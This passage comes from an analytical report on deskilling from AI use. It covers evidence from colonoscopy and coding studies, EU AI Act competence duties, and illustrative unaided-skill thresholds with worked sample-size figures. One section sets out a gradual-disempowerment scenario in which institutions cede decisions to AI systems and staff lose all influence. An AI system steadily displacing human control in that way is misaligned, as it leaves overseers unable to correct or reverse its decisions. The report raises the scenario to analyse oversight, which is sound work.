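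Sánchez identified this as the only direct evidence on unaided skill after exposure to AI, but a second study had appeared in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
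| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| When the later unaided examinations took place | While AI was in routine use for other patients | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more |
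| Detection rate before and after | 28.4 and 22.4 percent | Experienced: 28.3 and 27.2 percent. Inexperienced: 31.9 and 36.3 percent |

Neither change in the Norwegian study was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

That is plausible, but the Norwegian study could easily have missed a loss of this kind. The experienced doctors each performed about 174 examinations after the AI was removed. If their detection rate had dropped by six points for the first 20 and then recovered, the average would have fallen by only 0.7 points. Separate results for the first few examinations would have been more informative. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and many of the extra adenomas that AI finds are among the smallest. The estimate for experienced doctors ranges from a fall of about five points to a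 rise of about two, so a moderate loss remains possible.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it enough for their skill to fade.

The Polish study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain the result. For instance, if the centres used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the rest would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The doctors may also have paid less attention without the AI's prompts, which is more a matter of habit than lost ability.

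That distinction matters less for planning for an outage than for choosing a remedy. On the day the AI fails, doctors will still have the habits they formed while using it, as in Poland. But if performance recovers within a few dozen examinations, regular unaided sessions might be enough, while a lasting loss would call for retraining.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe an observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates held up over three years after AI was introduced. But doctors can improve with practice over that long, which could hide a loss of skill. The same problem applies to the Norwegian trainees. After adjusting for differences between patients, their detection rate was not significantly higher in the last phase than in the first, about 17 months earlier. Without a group that trained entirely without AI, nobody can tell whether they would otherwise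 have improved.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible way for AI use to go wrong, because people start to do worse on assessments they used to pass. But the decline is visible only if someone still assesses them without the AI. The Polish centres had the data to detect it because they still performed some examinations unaided, whereas a hospital that used AI for every patient would have no such data.

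### Developers and students

Shen and Tamkin's main experiment deals with non-acquisition. They randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. They had 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper gives this as 17 percent, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15.) The group was not significantly faster, although all its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time. The largest gap was on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which takes much the same skill as catching an AI system's mistakes.

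This study is close to the thought experiment that Macnamara and colleagues proposed in 2024, although the assisted group didn't gain much speed. Because participants were assigned at random, it is also stronger evidence of cause than anything from colonoscopy. But it measured only what people learned in at most 35 minutes with one library. The developers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn than someone who will use the library at work every day. However, the assistant only answered questions in a chat, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with tools that do more of the work on their own, as many coding tools now do.

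The paper's table shows that more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior in its summary. Developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so senior staff may also need protection when they learn something new.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Seven developers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, while four who had the AI write all the code averaged 39 percent. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, averaged 24 percent and were the slowest. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions might have learned more anyway. The pattern is worth testing by randomly assigning people to each approach.

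*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) adds a delayed test. It compared two groups of programming students, 29 with AI help and 26 without. Immediately afterwards, 85 percent of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, against 48 percent of those with AI. After 48 hours, the figures were 65 and 45 percent.

The gap was largest at the start, so on this measure the students with AI had learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which could explain some of the difference. Remembering a line of code is also very different from being able to write or check a program.

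There is stronger evidence that people fail to learn new skills when they use AI than that they lose skills they already have, though the evidence on learning covers only hours or days. Practice quotas and recency rules do little to help people learn skills they never had, so a company worried about its developers should probably start with how they learn a new system, and require them to solve some of the problems themselves before they use the assistant.

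### What the law requires of users

The EU's AI Act has provisions on the competence of people who use AI at work, and the stricter ones apply to high-risk systems. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

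Article 26 resembles a minimum competence requirement, but it sets no standard that people must meet. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that competence for periods when the AI is unavailable. A hospital could therefore appoint a well-qualified doctor to oversee a system and never test how she performs without it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force have moved the deadlines for high-risk systems, and so for these duties, to 2027 and 2028. Another law firm, A&O Shearman (2026), gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

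The other provision, Article 4, covers AI systems in general and already applies. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) describes how it changed. From February 2025, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they only have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

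The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the change on the grounds that strict obligations would not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, especially for smaller companies. The Council, which represents the member states, had wanted a purely voluntary provision, while the Parliament wanted a more prescriptive one. The final text removes even the vague threshold in the original. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guide from a German federal regulator, confirms that organisations don't need standardised training, certificates or regular advance checks by the authorities. It advises them to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if it leads to harm.

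Even the original Article 4 would not have preserved unaided skill. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to understand its opportunities and risks. An employee could have both and still be unable to do the job when the system is down.

Training in AI literacy may not be enough to protect people from wrong advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without these errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But it did not fully protect these physicians, and 20 hours is probably more training than most employers will offer.

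Article 4 concerns staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so it doesn't require anyone to look after the competence of someone who asks a chatbot a question at home.

Existing professional law may have more effect on individual users. Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has reportedly received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Doctors therefore have a reason to be able to judge the advice themselves, but, as with aviation guidance, nobody is required to measure whether they can.

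### Objections to an unaided floor

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* accepts that handing mental work to a tool is often useful and can free up effort for other things. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions contrary evidence from earlier technologies, which is another reason not to assume that every new tool makes people less capable.

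This objection is right about many tasks, and the inequality used for the sextant helps identify them. A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer to the calculation the user entered, and if it breaks, a replacement is cheap and usually within reach. Keeping up long division would therefore prevent almost no harm, too little to justify even a small amount of practice. People still need a rough sense of the right answer, so that they notice when they have typed an extra zero.

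The same reasoning can apply to individual skills within a job. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact command syntax to matter less as coding tools improve, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. They kept questions on debugging, reading code and underlying concepts, all of which people need to check AI-written code. A minimum skill requirement that made developers write everything from memory would waste a lot of their time.

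A minimum level of unaided skill is harder to justify where AI outperforms people. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 74 percent with ordinary resources and 76 percent when they also had GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial used only six cases, all on paper, but models have improved a great deal since then. If a doctor is less accurate than the system, requiring her to stay practiced at unaided diagnosis may protect nothing, and her corrections could make the results worse.

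Whether a doctor's review of an AI system's answers reduces errors depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad. Suppose, for illustration, that the system is right in 920 of 1,000 cases and she corrects 40 of the 80 errors. If she also wrongly overrules 2 percent of the correct answers, she adds about 18 errors, and the total falls from 80 to 58. If she wrongly overrules 10 percent, she adds 92, and the total rises to 132. She breaks even at about 4.3 percent. Her score when diagnosing alone doesn't determine either result, so an authority that relies on such reviews should test how well she judges the system's answers.

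A worker might still need to work alone when the AI system is down, but that doesn't always justify requiring a minimum level of unaided skill. Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small or zero if the organisation can safely delay the decision, suspend the service or rely on a second independent check. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy for a week, but an airline crew in flight has to land the aircraft.

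Gan and Gan also simulated organisations that check work for errors using an automated checker. The organisation with the best checker did no routine practice. It detected 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5 percent when the checker first failed. The organisation with the weakest checker detected 86.8 percent while its checker worked and 75.0 percent when it first failed. Even when the checkers were unavailable a fifth of the time, the organisation with the best checker missed only 8.8 percent of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest.

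These figures come from a model with invented inputs, but they show that letting a skill fade can be the better choice on average. The average is a poor guide if an error during an outage could be catastrophic, or if an attacker can choose when the outage happens. In those cases, requiring a minimum level of unaided skill can be worthwhile even though it makes the average outcome worse.

The third objection is that a competence floor protects the wrong thing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) worry that people could lose their influence over society through many small steps, without any sudden takeover by AI. They compare their scenario to one by Critch and Russell, in which institutions gradually hand control to AI systems because competition favours those that automate and deal with other automated firms. Individual skill would do little to prevent this. For example,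 every officer at a benefits agency could pass an unaided test each year while an AI system decides every claim and no officer may change the result. The agency would meet any competence floor, but its staff would have no influence over its decisions.

A competence floor can't solve that problem, and a regulator should not claim that it can. Influence depends on who has the power to make and reverse decisions, so it matters that Article 26 requires authority as well as competence. Competence is still necessary, because an officer who is allowed to overrule the system but can't recognise its mistakes will either approve everything or interfere at random.

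The scenario is also open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If that progress stalls, or a government withdraws a system it no longer trusts, the agency will need officers who can still decide claims themselves.

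## Setting a threshold for AI dependence, with worked figures

Since 2025, researchers and professional bodies have proposed several ways to limit dependence on AI or test people without it. Most of these proposals don't include a numerical threshold.

Endoscopists have come fairly close to setting a threshold. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, December 2025), the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy says departments should monitor indicators such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI. They may consider withdrawing the AI if it has unwanted effects, and may need a "washout period" without it to see how doctors perform on their own. In the vote on the monitoring statement, 92 percent agreed. But the society doesn't say how far the rate may fall before a department should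 act.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a framework for organisations, requires them to limit over-reliance and deskilling. Its measures include periodically reassessing patterns of reliance and making people take part in high-impact decisions. An organisation could adopt every listed measure without ever testing anyone with the AI off. Computing teachers have discussed such tests. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a workshop report, considers where in a curriculum AI-free assessment should require students to show unassisted work, but leaves open which fundamentals it should cover.

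*The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives figures from a simulation in which people must do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. The simulation scores their remaining capability on an index and treats 0.5 as the level needed for resilience. With no compulsory practice, the index settles at about 0.16. With 20 percent of tasks done unaided, equivalent to one day a week, it reaches 0.31. It passes the threshold only at 40 percent, where it reaches 0.53. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, so they can't be used to decide how much practice a real doctor needs.

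The paper also claims that each extra tenth of practice brings a larger gain, but in its figures the last step adds slightly less than the one before. It describes the FAA's safety alerts as effectively a mandatory practice policy, but the alerts are voluntary, and in the 2017 alert the FAA advises against quotas that lack scientific evidence.

The two thresholds below are illustrative constructions. No regulator or professional body has adopted them, and many of the figures are invented.

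### A hospital department

Suppose a department has 25 endoscopists, each performing 300 colonoscopies a year with AI that marks possible polyps. The unaided task is to find any adenomas with the AI off. The department turns the AI off one working day in five, which gives it 1,500 unaided examinations a year, or 60 per doctor. It fixes the days in advance, and the AI switches off automatically, so nobody can save it for difficult patients.

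The US already has a competence floor for this task. *ASGE/ACG Quality Task Force Updates Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Rex, 2024) summarises a standard from two specialist societies that a doctor should find an adenoma in at least 35 percent of patients aged 45 or over. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that doctors below that should "undertake remedial measures". AGA's *Expert weighs in on ADR-A as a colonoscopy quality metric* still gives 35 percent as the benchmark in 2026. But the target, as Rex summarises it, has no condition about AI, so a doctor could meet it with the AI on.

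The department can't simply apply that figure to patients of all ages either. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. A more useful reference is the department's own detection rate in the year before it introduced AI, adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The floor in this example is four percentage points below that rate.

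The department should use the adenoma detection rate as the trigger, but also track adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports an objection to the Polish study that adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced lesions did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is only partly convincing. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20 percent, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which matter more to patients, held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but there were only about 50 before AI and 40 after, too few to rule out a moderate change.

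### The number of examinations

The number of examinations needed depends on how large a fall the department wants to detect. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of examinations in each period, p₁ is the detection rate before, and p₂ is the rate after. The terms in square brackets measure how much single results vary by chance. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

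Budzyń and colleagues found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent). With p₁ = 0.284 and p₂ = 0.224, the bracketed term p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.203 + 0.174 = 0.377. Dividing by the squared difference between the rates, 0.06² = 0.0036, gives about 105, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 820 examinations in each period.

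| Fall to detect | Examinations in each period | Time for the department | Time for one doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28.4 to 18.4 percent | 277 | 2 months | 5 years |
| 28.4 to 22.4 percent | 821 | 7 months | 14 years |
| 28.4 to 25.4 percent | 3,422 | 27 months | 57 years |

The times assume 125 unaided examinations a month for the department and 60 a year for each doctor. Halving the fall to be detected roughly quadruples the number of examinations needed, so a department that wants to catch small losses would have to wait more than two years for each result.

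Even specialists can get this calculation wrong. Pedersen and colleagues planned their Norwegian trial to detect a change from 30 to 35 percent and calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase, but the formula gives 1,372. They may have treated the number needed for each phase as the total for both, since twice 688 is 1,376. Their experienced doctors did about 1,060 examinations in each phase, which by this formula gives roughly a 70 percent chance of detecting such a change. That is another reason not to read their result as proof that no skill was lost.

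The formula also wrongly treats examinations by the same doctor as independent. In *High quality colonoscopy*, half of the 48 doctors had detection rates between 28.8 and 38.1 percent. If a doctor at the top of that range goes on leave and one at the bottom takes over her patients, the department's rate falls even though nobody has lost skill.

The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ measures how much results from the same doctor resemble each other. The spread in that study implies a ρ of very roughly 0.01. With 60 examinations per doctor, the multiplier is 1.59, which raises the sample from 820 examinations to about 1,300. Comparing the same doctors in both periods cancels only part of this effect, because some doctors change more than others. In Poland, the unaided rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women doctors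 and by 2.9 points among the fourteen men.

The department's 1,500 unaided examinations a year are therefore enough for an annual check, provided the baseline includes as many. After the correction, the smallest statistically significant fall is about four points, so the floor is set at that level. If the true fall were six points, the measured result would drop below the floor about five times in six.

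The correction matters most when there are few doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* compared 3,000 patients examined by doctors who had trained with AI with 3,000 examined by doctors who had trained without it. The AI was off during all of these examinations. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, cite its finding that the AI-trained doctors were better at detection. But each group had only three doctors, so one unusually good doctor could account for much of the difference.

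### Testing individual doctors

The table shows that individual doctors cannot be judged by their AI-free days. *Correlation between adenoma detection rate and other quality indicators* recommends at least 300 consecutive examinations for a sound individual rate. Reaching 300 would take five years here, and the margin of error would still be about five percentage points either way. MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Which is the better polyp detection metric*, calculated that with 200 examinations in each period, a change between rates of 26 and 36 percent has only a 61 percent chance of being detected. One experienced Norwegian doctor's rate nearly doubled, from 13 detections in 91 examinations to 13 in 47, but by the usual test even that could be chance.

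Individuals therefore need a standard test with the same cases for everyone. In this example, each doctor works without AI and watches 100 short video clips from real colonoscopies, 60 showing a polyp and 40 showing none. To pass, the doctor must find at least 48 of the polyps and report a polyp in no more than eight of the clips without one.

Suppose the clips are about equally hard. A competent doctor who finds 85 percent of such polyps would still score below 48 about 11 percent of the time. If all 25 doctors were that good, two or three would fail each round by bad luck. The department can let anyone who fails take a second test with different clips, and act only on two failures. A competent doctor would fail both tests about 1 percent of the time, but a weak doctor, who finds only 70 percent, would pass about 11 percent of the time instead of 6.

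Another 20 clips would show the AI's markings, including missed polyps and harmless folds marked by mistake. Lei and colleagues suggest simulations like these, where the doctor and the AI disagree. They would rather define what doctors must be able to do with AI than withhold it during training. That is reasonable for trainees, but a doctor who uses the AI well may still perform poorly without it, so the department needs both sets of clips.

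A video test measures whether the doctor recognises a polyp on the screen, but not whether she steers the camera well enough to bring it into view. The department should therefore keep the real examinations as its check on the whole group.

The department should give the first test before the AI arrives and the second three months after it arrives, since the fall in Poland appeared within about that time. After that, every six months seems reasonable, though nobody has measured how fast this skill fades. If hardly anyone's score changes between tests, the department can lengthen the interval.

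### After a breach

If the department's rate falls below the floor, it should first look for explanations other than skill, starting with patient mix. If the share of patients aged 60 or over dropped by ten percentage points, the overall rate would fall by about two points, based on the Polish rates for the two age groups. AGA's article notes that patients returning for surveillance tend to have more adenomas, so a change in their share would also affect the rate. The Polish centres also took many extra patients from their waiting lists when the national screening programme stopped in January 2022, and performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period.

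Even if the patients hadn't changed and no doctor had lost any skill, two or three of every 100 departments using this threshold would breach it each year by chance. A breach should therefore start an inquiry within a month, with every doctor taking the video test early, and should not lead directly to penalties.

If the tests confirm the loss, the department adds AI-free days. *AI as Teammate* recommends the same remedy for deskilling, which is to restore the practice that the AI displaced. If the rate hasn't recovered after six months, the department withdraws the AI for a while, as the European society's statement allows.

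A doctor who fails both video tests does her AI-free examinations with a colleague watching until she passes. She can keep using the AI on other days, unless she also failed the clips in which the AI was wrong. Taking her off the AI-free days altogether would be a mistake, because she would lose the practice she needs and the department's rate would improve because it no longer included its weakest doctor's results.

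Refusals can distort the rate in the same way. A department can count a doctor who declines the test as having failed it, but it can't apply that rule to patients. If the patients at highest risk insist on having the AI, those examined without it will have fewer adenomas, and the rate will fall even if the doctors' skill hasn't changed. The department should record which patients switch days and check whether they differ from the rest.

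### The cost of the AI-free days

The main harm may be to patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, doctors would miss adenomas that they would have found with AI in about 120 of the 1,500 patients examined without it each year. In the Polish centres, the detection rate after AI arrived was 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it, which would mean about 44 patients. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and for doctors like them the harm would be close to zero.

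The Polish figures also suggest that the trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, no better than the 28.4 percent they found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in earlier trials, exposure to AI may have made doctors worse at examinations without it, which would have made AI look better by comparison. The data are limited, but a department with a baseline can check the benefit for itself by comparing its current AI-assisted rate with its old unaided one.

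If the AI helps a lot, patients lose too much when one day in five is AI-free. The department could cut the AI-free days to one in ten and rely more on the video tests, but it would then have to wait two years for each group result. If the AI helps very little, patients lose almost nothing on AI-free days, but the department also has less reason to keep the AI.

### A threshold for the whole population

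Suppose a government wants to know whether people are losing the ability to check facts for themselves. The unaided task is to settle a factual question without AI, for example whether two common medicines are safe to take together or whether a quoted crime figure is right. Each participant gets five questions and 40 minutes at a supervised computer, with chatbots and AI-written search summaries blocked. To meet the standard, a participant must answer at least four questions correctly and name a source that supports each of those answers.

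Suppose 70 percent meet it in the first survey, and the government decides that a fall to 65 percent would be too much. The same formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.05², or about 1,370 people in each wave. The smallest statistically significant fall would be about 3.5 points, so a fall of that size would trigger a second look. A survey every two years would probably be enough, because a change in a whole population's habits should take time to show.

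A sample of that size is only large enough to estimate a national average. If people under 25 are a tenth of adults and the share of them with the skill fell from 70 to 40 percent, the national figure would drop by only three points, and the survey would miss that drop more often than not. People under 25 are also the most likely never to have learned the skill. Measuring five age groups separately would take about 6,900 people.

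Supervision is expensive but hard to avoid, because people use AI in unsupervised tests even when told not to. Suppose a quarter of participants used AI at home and all of them passed. A true fall in the pass rate from 70 to 65 percent would then appear as a fall from 77.5 to 73.75 percent, and the survey would need about 2,050 people to detect it.

Refusal is a worse problem here than in the hospital, because nobody has to take part. Suppose that in the first wave 60 percent of the people who would pass agree to take the test, but only 40 percent of those who would fail. The measured pass rate would be 78 percent, when the true rate is 70. If the true rate then fell to 65 percent and participation among those who would fail dropped to 30 percent, the measured rate would rise to 79 percent. The government should therefore offer everyone the same payment, publish the participation rate with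 each result, and follow up a sample of the people who refused.

It is also hard to keep the questions equally difficult over time, because the web changes. A question that one official page answers today may be much harder in four years if unreliable pages push that page far down the search results. The survey can repeat some questions in each wave and give part of the sample a frozen copy of the web from the first year. If people do worse only on the live web, finding reliable information has become harder. If they also do worse on the frozen copy, their skill has probably declined.

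Even a real decline might have nothing to do with AI, since schooling could have got worse or people might be trying less hard. Comparing heavy and light users of chatbots would help a little, but the two groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

The government has no licence to withhold, so it can respond only with public measures. A fall of 3.5 points would trigger a repeat survey within six months and an investigation of which groups had declined. If the repeat confirmed the fall, the government would fund schools and libraries to teach people how to find and check sources. It should publish these steps before the first survey, or it will be tempted to explain away an awkward result.

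It could also ask chatbot companies to change their products. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that showed learners what their recent use of an AI assistant meant for their own practice. Learners who received it handed fewer answers over to the AI, and on a later test without the AI they performed close to, but no better than, people who had never had the assistant. Such feedback may prevent some loss of skill, but it isn't a substitute for teaching.

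### Floors, quotas and caps compared

Both examples use a competence floor. A practice quota or a cap on use would be easier to run in the hospital, but people could meet any of the three and still lose the skill.

| Form | Hospital department | How doctors could meet it without the skill | Whole population | How the public could meet it without the skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence floor | Unaided detection rate no more than four points below the rate before AI | Find one adenoma and stop looking carefully | At least 65 percent of adults pass the fact-checking test | Schools coach people on the kinds of question in the test |
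| Practice quota | 60 unaided examinations a year for each doctor | Rush the examinations, or do them all in January | One hour of AI-free research a week | Copy the answers from a chatbot and log the hour |
| Cap on use | AI on for at most 80 percent of examinations | Do the rest without much care | A daily limit on questions to chatbots | Use the day's few questions for everything that needs thought |

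Under the hospital floor, a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three scores the same as a doctor who finds all four. MacKenzie and colleagues call this weakness "one and done". They found that counting adenomas per colonoscopy avoids it and is slightly better at detecting changes, which is another reason to track both measures.

A quota depends on records of practice, and AI can produce those too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studies people with years of practice history on a digital platform and points out that the output doesn't show whether the learner or the AI did the work. It compares those histories with performance in evaluations that prohibit AI. This is less of a problem for a hospital than for a school, because the hospital's equipment records when the AI was on. But a hospital with a quota of 60 examinations still needs to test its doctors' unaided skill, and if the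 test is good, the doctors who pass easily may not need all 60.

In the department, the cap and the quota are equivalent because every doctor performs 300 examinations. Neither measures how a doctor uses the AI when it is on. *Designing Against Deskilling* concludes that deskilling depends more on how people interact with AI than on whether they have it. A doctor who searches the screen herself before looking at the AI's markings probably keeps more of her skill than one who waits for a marking to appear, though both would count as 80 percent use.

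Quotas and caps are close to unworkable for the population as a whole. A quota of one hour a week for 50 million adults would take up about 1.4 million working years annually. A cap would require the government to monitor everyone's chatbot use across all companies' products, a serious intrusion to protect a skill that some people have never had. The survey takes about an hour each for fewer than 1,400 people every two years, and nobody else has to change what they do unless it finds a problem.
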